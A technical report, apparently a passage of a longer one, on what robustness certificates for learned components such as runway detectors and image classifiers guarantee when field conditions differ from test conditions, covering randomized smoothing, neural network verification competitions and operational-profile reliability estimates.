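# Certifying the robustness of learned components when field conditions differ from test conditions

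## What a robustness certificate says and what it assumes

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Examples include an image classifier in an aircraft and a risk score in a hospital. Such a component is tested before it goes into service, but on particular images or patients and in a particular season, and conditions in service differ. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, that the component's output or error stays within limits when its inputs change in specified ways. People disagree about how much a certificate is worth once conditions have drifted from those of the test, and some of the confusion comes from the word "certificate" itself.

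### Two meanings of certification

In aviation law, certification is an official act. The European Union's civil aviation safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), defines it as a form of recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", that a product, part or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. A certificate is the document that attests to this compliance. An aircraft design receives a type certificate when the applicant has shown compliance and no feature makes the design unsafe to operate. An individual aircraft keeps its airworthiness certificate only while its owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

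Machine-learning researchers use "certification" in a much narrower sense. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) defines a certification of a classifier at an input x as a radius R greater than zero such that every input within distance R of x receives the same class as x. This is a property of a mathematical function, which holds as long as the function stays the same and involves no authority or list of requirements.

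In this report, a robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee, and an approval is a regulator's or auditor's decision that a component may be used. A certificate can be part of the evidence for an approval, but a component can have either one without the other.

### The test, the field and the gap between them

A runway detector, for example, marks the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides an open dataset for building such detectors, with 14,433 synthetic training images from 16 airports and 2,221 synthetic test images from 40 airports, chosen to test the detector on runways absent from its training data. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expands the dataset to about 110,000 images of 260 airports, rendered by five virtual globes and flight simulators. It reserves half of the airports for testing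 and includes only clear weather.

The test distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the test inputs and their correct answers come. In LARD 2.0, the engineers built P with a generator that draws aircraft positions uniformly from the permitted ranges, thirty for each runway and image source, so a quiet runway counts as much as a busy one. The field distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs and correct answers that the component meets in use. For an airline that flies mostly to four airports, in every season and often through haze, Q is quite different from this P. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and engineers usually classify shifts by what stays the same between the two distributions.

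Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. The joint distribution changes from p(x)·p(y | x) to q(x)·p(y | x), where x is the image and y the answer. Field images may show more coastal runways than the test images did, for instance, or have a different texture. Such a shift can severely degrade performance. A detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane test images but poorly on those from all four other sources.

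The standard tool here is the density ratio, q(x)/p(x): how many times more likely an input is in the field than in the test. If coastal airports supply 10% of the test images and 50% of the field images, each coastal image has a ratio of 5. Weighting the test results by these ratios turns the test average into the field average. This fails for inputs that P doesn't cover. A clear-weather dataset contains no fog, so the ratio for a foggy image is infinite, and reweighting can't make up for the missing images. Ratios can also grow without limit among inputs that P does cover, in which case a handful of test images receives most of the weight and the estimate has high variance. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) calls unbounded ratios "quite common", and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points to the high variance they cause.

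Label shift is the reverse case. The classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, so p(y)·p(x | y) becomes q(y)·p(x | y). Suppose a detector has the simpler job of deciding whether a frame contains a runway at all. Half of the test frames contain one, and the detector finds 98% of the runways and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other frames. Then 98% of its alarms are correct. If only one frame in ten contains a runway during a real flight, about 84% of its alarms are correct, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged.

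Conditional shift means that the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, if an airport closes a runway overnight, the asphalt looks the same in the morning, but a system that steers towards it is now wrong. Bougacha and colleagues demonstrated this incidentally when they scored two detectors twice on the same images and predictions, changing only which runways counted as correct answers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well predicted boxes match true ones. When only runways that the aircraft was approaching from within the permitted cone counted, the detector trained on those alone scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.63. When runways just outside the permitted ranges counted too, the first detector scored 0.65 and the other 0.69. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which uses the common alternative name "concept shift", ranks this as the hardest type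 of shift because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Handling it therefore requires new labelled examples.

Unlabeled field inputs do not show which of these shifts has occurred. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia predictor trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which showed the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. If the mix of X-rays has changed but the probability of disease given a particular X-ray has not, that figure may be about right. If there is an epidemic, the predictor's base rate is out of date and the true share is probably higher than 5%. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about what P and Q have in common, and without one, Lipton and colleagues write, "the task is impossible".

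### A proof for each input and an average over inputs

A certificate for a linear classifier is simple enough to work out by hand. The classifier assigns a class by the sign of w·x + b, and the distance from an input x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the distance is 20/5 = 4, so no change to x shorter than 4 can alter the class.

No such formula exists for neural networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides the available methods into exact ones, which determine whether a class-changing input exists within a given distance, and conservative ones, which return either a proof or nothing, sometimes even when the input is safe. The paper's own method, randomized smoothing, takes a vote of the classifier over many noisy copies of the input and computes a certified radius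 from the vote. The theorem behind it "assumes nothing about f", the underlying classifier, and makes no assumption about the distribution of images. The guarantee has a probability of error, but this comes from sampling the noise and does not depend on how the images were chosen. A certificate for an image of a runway in Toulouse is therefore equally valid whether or not the test set included Toulouse.

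A long list of radii is of little use to a buyer or a regulator, so researchers condense it into certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the component classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. So out of every 100 test images, 18 were classified correctly but without a proof to that radius, and 33 were not classified correctly.

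Each of the 49 proofs behind the 49% is about one image and doesn't depend on a distribution, but the percentage is an average that describes only the distribution the images came from. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes this dependence explicit by defining certified accuracy as a probability over examples drawn from a distribution D. If D changes from P to Q, certified accuracy can change even though every proof still holds. For example, if certified accuracy is 20% on images from the coastal airports and 60% on all others, it is 56% in the test, where 10% of images are coastal, and 40% in the field, where 50% are.

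More test images make the estimate under P more precise but do not reduce the uncertainty about Q. Even the gain in precision may be smaller than expected from the number of images. The 2,221 synthetic test images in the first LARD dataset show only 79 runways, and many pictures of one runway are far from independent of each other, as Ducoffe and colleagues remark about their training images.

The other common summary, the average certified radius, is also an average over the test set, with the radius counted as zero for every wrong prediction. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers had assessed certified models on the assumption that test data follow the training distribution. They found that the average certified radius falls steeply on images with fog or frost.

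An authority cannot rely on the proofs alone and ignore the average, because safety targets are themselves averages. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example from civil aviation, where a failure with minor consequences may occur with a probability of at most one in a thousand per flight hour. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so its errors are random only because its inputs are. Pai therefore writes the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the model gets wrong. If those probabilities come from the test conditions, the result is the failure rate under those conditions.

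### Soundness and relevance

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verification algorithm sound when every property it reports as true is true, and they show that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic need not hold for the network as it runs on real hardware. A sound certificate can still understate how robust a model is. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports an average gap of 3.4 times between certified radii and those found by an optimisation search. Such certificates give less assurance than the model would support, but what they state is still true.

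A certificate is relevant if what it states covers what happens in use, and even a sound certificate can fail this test. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, whether or not the present prediction is correct. A classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input would therefore earn a certificate at every point, yet be useless. They conclude that today's guarantees may amount to "security theater". That seems too harsh a verdict on certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions and would give their constant classifier a low score. In the field, however, operators can compute the radius but cannot check whether the prediction is correct, because they do not have the correct answers. The objection therefore applies when conditions change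 from P to Q.

A certificate's relevance also depends on which changes its radius measures. Brightening a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by one level out of 255, which no viewer would notice, moves it by about 1.5 in the distance that Cohen and colleagues use. That is three times the radius for their 49% result. Fog alters pixels by far more than one level, so a certificate of that size is no evidence that a detector can cope with fog, although it may. Cullen and colleagues raise the same problem for rotations and shifts of the image, which the usual distances are unlikely to cover.

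The problem also affects averages such as certified accuracy. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues from crash and disengagement reports on automated cars that a process can record events accurately and still not support the claim people draw from it. It holds that a claim about a deployed system applies to the population defined by the deployment distribution. By that standard, certified accuracy on test airports is an accurate measurement of the wrong population, unless somebody gives a reason to think that the test and deployment populations agree.

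### Three questions and five approaches

Anyone relying on a certificate outside the test has to ask how that kind of certificate depends on the test conditions, and how far they can bound the gap between P and Q before release. Whether a certificate should be tied to the field distribution at all is also a policy question, since people may know little about that distribution in advance.

Researchers and regulators have taken five approaches to differences between test and field conditions. The first is to rely on guarantees for single inputs, which hold wherever the input comes from. The second is to weight the evidence by an operational profile, which lists how likely each kind of input is expected to be in use. The third is for regulators to approve a component only for a declared set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The fourth is to prove a bound that holds for every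 distribution in an uncertainty set, usually all those within a chosen distance of P, in the hope that the set includes Q. The fifth is to use field data to compute or correct the guarantee.

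## The case for guarantees that hold input by input

An attacker who wants a camera to misread a road sign picks inputs after studying the model, and picks different ones once its developers have defended it, so no sample collected before release can represent them. Cullen and colleagues describe the history of such defences as a game of cat and mouse. Developers trained models to withstand attacks that alter an image in a single step, attackers switched to attacks with several steps, and newer attacks then defeated the next defence. A proof that no input within a given distance of the original changes the predicted class covers every attack within that distance, including those that nobody has invented yet.

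The argument also applies to unintended changes. An engineer who relies on a proof for an individual input doesn't need to estimate the field distribution Q, and an operator can compute a new proof during operation for the image the camera has just taken.

Unlike ordinary test accuracy, certified accuracy also sets a lower bound on accuracy under attacks of limited size. If an attacker alters every image in a test set however it chooses, but by less than 0.5, the ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% at that radius will still get at least 49% of them right, apart from a small sampling error.

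### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier f and a noise level σ. Their smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every pixel value. Let pA be the probability of that class under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same class to every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

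where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all f with the same votes at x, the one that loses the most is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its vote for the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of length 1 lowers this worst-case vote from 99% to 63%, and the top class keeps its majority until the length reaches 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger region from the vote shares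 alone.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It runs 100 noisy copies of the image through f to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit for pA, and sets pB to one minus that limit. If the limit is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains. The chance that it returns too large a radius is at most 0.1% for each image. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit for pA is about 0.99993, which allows a radius of only 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, whereas a prediction from 100 copies, without a radius, took 0.15 seconds.

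More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys detail in the image. On ImageNet, the best noise level was 0.25 for a radius of 0.5 and 1.0 for a radius of 3. Raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

The training data also affect the radius, although they do not appear in the theorem. If f has not learned to recognise noisy images, its votes are split among more classes and the radius shrinks. The guarantee may therefore cover only very small changes to an unfamiliar image, which is consistent with the smaller radii under fog and frost.

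A certified radius of 1.16 gives some protection against a dead pixel or a speck of dust on the lens, but almost none against a change of light. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so brightening all of them by b, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by b × √3072, or 55.4b. That distance reaches 1.16 at b = 0.021, just over 5 steps out of 255, and a cloud passing in front of the sun easily changes the brightness by more. When a change is confined to fewer values, each value can change by more within the radius. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or a hundred of them by 25 steps each.

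### Bound propagation and complete verification

Smoothing certifies a voting version of the classifier, with a small chance of error, whereas bound propagation certifies the network itself without sampling. It starts with a set of inputs, such as all images in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 2 steps out of 255. For each neuron in the first layer, the program computes the lowest and highest values it can take on this set, then carries these limits forward layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network classifies every input in the set correctly.

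Simple intervals are quick to compute but loose. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1. This looseness builds up from layer to layer. Better methods express each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input, so the two copies cancel. Even these methods can fail to certify a robust network.

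Exact methods, also called complete methods, remove the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. Most of the networks in question use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Where a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier treats the two cases separately, and the neuron is exactly linear in each. It computes new bounds for each case and splits again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. Given enough time, this "branch and bound" search either proves the property or finds an input that violates it.

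The number of cases a verifier must check can double with every neuron that needs splitting. Better software can delay this growth but probably can't eliminate it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that shows why. Its designer translated 3-SAT logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a puzzle has a solution exactly when some input violates the network's property. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, but all known algorithms for 3-SAT take exponential time in the worst case. The worst case need not arise in practice, and four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

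The competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do now. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. A year later, the competition had grown to 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The 2026 benchmarks contain 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

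That is 94%, but the benchmarks' designers choose the problems and often leave out the easy ones, so the figure doesn't measure the share of images in the world that a verifier can handle. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of them allow changes to only a few pixels. It also proved 123 of 200 properties of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, but the networks had at most 76,000 parameters and the changes were of only one step out of 255. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. A false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, because the designers had removed images with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

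Verifiers also have bugs, so an authority that accepts a certificate is trusting the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, made no such error. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

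Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, which includes the network's computed worst-case bounds in the training loss. Konstantin Kaulen used a recent method of certified training to train six networks for the 2026 competition. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network reached an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 steps in every pixel value. For changes of up to 8 steps, the same design reached 57.2% ordinary accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. On harder photographs in 200 classes, certified accuracy was about 28% for changes of up to one step.

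These proofs cover uniform changes in brightness up to the stated number of steps. For such changes, the 8-step guarantee is better than the smoothing radius of 1.16, but this network gets more than four in ten photographs wrong even when they are undisturbed.

Verification time now limits certified training too. Of 60,000 attempts to settle a property of these six networks, 2,994 ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Widening the 2-step CIFAR-10 network raised its ordinary accuracy to 85.4% but lowered its certified accuracy to 60.3%, while the share of unfinished attempts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. Because that rise was larger than the fall in certified accuracy, the wider network may well be more robust and simply harder to verify. On a selection of 60 properties of these networks that included many hard ones, the best tool settled 38.

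### Proofs over a whole input region

The proofs so far have each covered the neighbourhood of one image, but when a network has few inputs, a verifier can cover a whole region of operation. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers wrote ten properties, each giving ranges for the inputs and a condition on the advice. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems.

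The first attempts at verification took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the rule held in 139 and found a counterexample in the other 47. The counterexamples are useful too, because they show engineers a concrete situation in which the network breaks the rule, so they can change the network or the rule.

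If a proof of this kind shows that a property holds at every point of the region, the property holds with probability one under any field distribution that stays inside the region, regardless of how P and Q differ. Checking five numbers is enough to detect when the aircraft leaves the region. No test set, however large, can provide this guarantee. Ladner and colleagues also describe neural controllers with two to six inputs for which the proof has to cover the entire bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 of these problems, half of them with proofs.

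Dividing each of five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check one by one. Dividing the 3,072 values of even a tiny image the same way gives a number of boxes with 3,073 digits. Faster computers would not remove a second obstacle, which is that nobody can write down the set of all pixel patterns that show a runway. For a collision-avoidance network, by contrast, engineers can state the region and the rule in numbers.

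For images, global Lipschitz methods are a partial substitute. As Cullen and colleagues explain, these methods limit how fast a network's outputs can change anywhere in the input space. The developer then builds a classifier that abstains near its boundaries, so that no two inputs within a chosen distance of each other get different classes, though one of them may get no class. This guarantee holds for every possible input and can be computed ten times as fast as smoothing, but the certified distances are often smaller. The drawback in service is that the classifier sometimes abstains, and how often depends on the images that arrive.

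### Certified regions that resemble real changes

If pixel distance is a poor measure of changes in brightness or rotation, one remedy is to certify the brightness or angle directly. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding random noise to the settings of a transformation instead of to the pixels. To certify brightness, for example, it takes the classifier's most common prediction over copies of the image with random brightness, and the guarantee then covers a range of brightness.

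This works directly when two transformations in a row are equivalent to one of the same kind, as with two changes of brightness. Rotation is harder because the computer has to interpolate between pixels after each turn, so turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 does not give quite the same picture as turning it by 30. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and calculate the greatest possible pixel distance between the image at any angle in between and its nearest sampled neighbour. If the ordinary certified radius at every sampled angle is larger than this distance, the certified regions overlap and cover the whole range of angles.

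The table gives their results for ImageNet next to those of an ordinary network, which has an accuracy of 74.4% on undisturbed images.

| Change to the image | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the certified model under the strongest attack tried | Accuracy of the ordinary network under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness, each up to ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
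| Rotation, up to ±30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The result for brightness is impressive. A brightness change of 40% moves an image of this size by about 155 in pixel distance, if we ignore pixels that reach the end of the scale. That is about 300 times the radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues certified. The results for rotation and scaling are much less impressive. The certified model does about as well as the ordinary network under rotation and worse under scaling, so a buyer gives up accuracy in return for the proof. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

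Like the pixel radius, these certificates hold for any input from any source. They cover only a list of changes that someone could write as formulas, and real cameras rarely rotate an image without also changing it in other ways. Li and colleagues allow for this by certifying rotation and brightness together with a further pixel change of up to 0.05. This leaves a certified accuracy of 26.6%, and 0.05 is still a very small allowance. For fog, snow and frost, they measured accuracy but offered no certificate.

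A certificate can cover a physical change, such as camera movement, and still be far from everyday use. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, researchers used a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms to calculate how every pixel varies as the camera moves. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, which is less than any robot moves by vibrating.

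When nobody has a formula for a change in conditions, researchers train a generative model on examples of the change. The 2026 competition includes one such benchmark from the team behind the verifier Marabou. A generator takes a picture of a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers that describe a distortion, in this case a sideways slant, and produces the distorted picture. The researchers connect the generator to the classifier and treat the two as one network. The verifier must then show that the classifier correctly labels every picture the generator can produce from a given digit while the distortion numbers stay within a given distance of their typical values. Six tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

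The method replaces thousands of pixel values with a handful of inputs, which makes something like a whole-region proof possible for a vision system. In another benchmark, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A verifier can then check the network that steers by this view over ranges of those four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 problems in this benchmark.

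The proof still depends on data, however, because the generator learned the distortion from examples. If engineers train it on light fog, the certificate covers the generator's version of light fog but not thick fog. The difference between P and Q remains, but it is now between the generator's training images and the field. It may be harder to notice there because the final result still looks like a mathematical proof.

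Failures also become harder to interpret. In a third benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The two best tools each found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A counterexample may mean the second network misjudged a good picture or the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance, and the verifier's output doesn't show which.

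I still count learned perturbations as progress because engineers can inspect a generator's pictures and compare them with real ones, which they cannot do with a ball in pixel space. But that comparison requires field data, so a certificate that depends on it is no longer independent of the distribution.

### The case against, and what defenders can reply

A certificate does not show whether a prediction is correct, and Cullen and colleagues raise several other objections. One is that an image can carry a certificate after an attacker has altered it. The radius is then the distance from the altered image to the nearest change of class, which may be the distance back to the right answer. An operator therefore can't tell from a certificate whether an attack has taken place.

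Defenders have a good reply to this. Suppose an attacked image has a certified radius of 0.5. Every image within 0.5 of it has the same class, so the attacker must have moved the original by at least 0.5 to change its class. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant when attackers keep within the certified distance. But the reply also needs a reason to think that real attackers will do so, and no theorem about the network can provide one.

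They also argue that certificates can help attackers rule out changes that are not worth trying, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This seems a fair precaution but a weak objection to certificates as such. Changes inside the certified radius would fail even if the radius were secret, so publishing it makes successful attacks easier to find but does not create them.

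The mismatch between distances is more serious. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate in one distance may protect against only much smaller changes in another. For an image with d values, a radius r in straight-line distance guarantees only r/√d when an attacker may change every value by the same amount. With 3,072 values and a radius of 1.16, this gives 0.021, the same figure as in the brightness example. Defenders can choose a distance that fits the expected change, as Li and colleagues did, or combine several certificates. Either way, they must decide in advance which changes matter, and for natural shifts that requires knowledge of field conditions.

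Cullen and colleagues add that current certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that no viewer would notice. This is hard to dispute for images, where the proofs cover changes of a few brightness steps. The objection carries little weight for ACAS Xu, where the certified regions are ranges of flight conditions that engineers chose because they matter.

Cullen and colleagues consider two replies to the charge of "security theater": that any certified improvement is better than none, and that the current audience consists of specialists. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead less expert users to neglect other protections. This is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how people read the word, and they call for research on the matter. Reporting the radius as "5 steps of brightness" instead of "certified robust" would remove much of the danger.

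Defenders of input-by-input guarantees can't use those guarantees to answer the objection about correctness, because a certified radius doesn't show how often the model will be right about the images it receives in the field. A proof that covers a whole region of inputs avoids this problem because it proves the required property directly. For an image classifier, someone still has to estimate what the camera will see.

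## The case for weighting guarantees by expected use

Suppose a camera system misreads 0.1% of the images it takes in daylight and 2% of those it takes at dusk. If it takes one image in ten at dusk, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. If it takes four in ten at dusk in winter, the same system has an error rate of 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, about three times as high.

The main reason to tie a certificate to the field distribution Q is that safety targets are averages over use. The camera system has different error rates in summer and winter, so comparing it with a target requires weighting each rate by the system's expected use in that season.

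Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to crash reports on automated cars. A fleet that drives more miles, or harder ones, has more opportunities to crash, so a crash count doesn't measure risk unless it is related to exposure. They treat exposure as part of what an evaluation measures rather than as a later correction.

### From a safety target to a limit for each image

Pai shows how a target for an aircraft becomes a requirement on a neural network, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Pilots look out for these signs anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. The sign detector's share of the permitted failures comes from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. The detector may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

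The detector processes 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6, so a sign goes unconfirmed only if the detector misses it in 7 or more. If the detector misses each image independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of this. The target allows p to be about 0.124, which Pai rounds down to 0.1. The detector can therefore miss one image in ten while the system still meets its stricter limit.

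Pai calculates that checking the requirement takes 26,393 independent images if the measured miss rate is to be within 0.012 of the true rate with 99.9% confidence. That number is manageable, but the images must come from a representative distribution, so someone has to know what the aircraft will encounter.

Independence matters too, because the 12 images come from the same few seconds and share the same light. Suppose the detector misses 30% of images at dusk and just under 8% in daylight, and one taxi operation in ten takes place at dusk. The average miss rate is then 10%, as required. But the detector misses 7 or more of the 12 images in 3.9% of dusk operations, so the overall failure rate is about 39 in 10,000, or 19 times the target. The designer therefore needs to know the error rate in each condition and how often each condition occurs.

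### Operational profiles for conventional software

Engineers called such a list of frequencies an operational profile long before neural networks were common. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes it as a quantitative characterisation of how people will use a system. Musa, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used profiles to decide how much development and testing each function should get.

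Slides by Musa (1999) give part of a usage profile for a telephone product called Fone Follower. Among calls with no pager involved, an answered voice call has a probability of 0.18 and an unanswered one has a probability of 0.17. A fax call has a probability of 0.15. A tester with 1,000 tests to run would allocate 180, 170 and 150 of them to these operations. The share of tests that fail then directly estimates the failure rate that customers will see.

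Testing weighted by expected use also stops engineers from working on bugs that rarely matter. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs in some systems would have taken 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear, so removing one of them makes almost no difference to users.

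An engineer can list the operations of a telephone service, but an image classifier has only one operation, which is to classify an image. Because the number of possible input images is enormous, the classifier's profile has to be a probability distribution over them.

### Building a failure rate from small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, worked out how to combine such a profile with evidence about robustness. The quantity they want is the failure probability that Pai writes as a sum over wrongly handled inputs, here in the form of an integral:

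λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x. They approximate the integral by a sum over small cells,

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

in which Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the chance of an error there.

The main example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points on a square with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

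Zhao and colleagues first divide the square into cells so small that each should contain only one class. The closest points of different classes in the data were 0.004013 apart, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, giving a 250 × 250 grid. They expect the same step to work for images, because earlier researchers found that the minimum distance between images of different classes in several datasets was larger than the changes that robustness tests usually consider.

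Next, they estimate how likely an input is to fall in each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every data point and adds the bumps up. Engineers can use unlabelled records from similar systems, but the data must represent actual use. Developers often collect training data in equal numbers per class instead.

The third step is to estimate the chance of an error in each cell by running random points from the cell through the classifier and counting the wrong answers. This requires a right answer for the cell. If the cell contains labelled data from only one class, that class is the right answer. If it contains no labelled data, Zhao and colleagues use the classifier's most common prediction. If it contains both classes, they count every point in it as an error.

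A formal proof can replace the random points. If a verifier proves that the classifier is right on 80% of a cell, the assessor can count the other 20% as errors. This turns guarantees for single inputs into evidence about a failure rate.

The last step is to multiply the estimates and add the products. If the estimates are assumed to be independent, their uncertainties can be combined to give an upper bound on λ with a stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify.

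They applied the method to the Siemens data, two artificial datasets of the same kind, and two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error, all cells equal | Average error, weighted by profile | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
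| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | none given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none given |

Weighting by expected use can raise or lower the estimate. In the Siemens data, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most inputs also fall, so weighting raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. On MNIST, weighting lowers the estimate by about two thirds.

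The upper bounds for the points are less convincing. The method assumes that the data come from the profile. If so, the error on a test set from the same source estimates the same λ, yet on the sparse data the test error is almost ten times the upper bound. Much of this gap more likely comes from the rule for empty cells, which treats the classifier's own vote as the right answer. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method records no error there. The gap is much smaller on the dense data, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the low cell averages as a sign of a robust classifier, though they do call the rule a strong assumption if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly. The stated confidence covers sampling error but not a mistake in an assumption like this.

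Images have far too many cells to check, so Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and checked only the most probable ones. They checked 170,000 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, which takes about 20 and 43 hours respectively at their reported speeds. To be safe, an assessor can count every unchecked cell as an error. But if the checked cells cover 99% of use, this adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate, far too much for a strict target.

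### Sampling images and assessing whole systems

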